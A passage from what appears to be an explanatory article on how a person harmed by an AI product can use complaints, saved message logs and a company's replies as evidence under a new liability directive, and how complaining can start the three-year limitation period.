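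The complaint could also help the victim obtain stronger evidence. Under the new directive, a claimant has to make a plausible case before a court will order disclosure, and a complaint with a saved copy of the messages or edit history could help make it. Yao argues that missing or selective logs should count against whoever controlled them. A court would have more reason to accept that argument if the company lost its logs after a complaint asked it to keep them. The company's reply may be even more useful, because American courts generally let a claimant use the other side's own statements against it. OpenAI's acknowledgement in September would have been far better evidence than anything the moderator could have written in June.

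Complaining can also weaken the victim's legal position. Under the directive, a claimant has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If the woman names the right company in her complaint, the company could later cite the complaint to argue that the three years had already begun.
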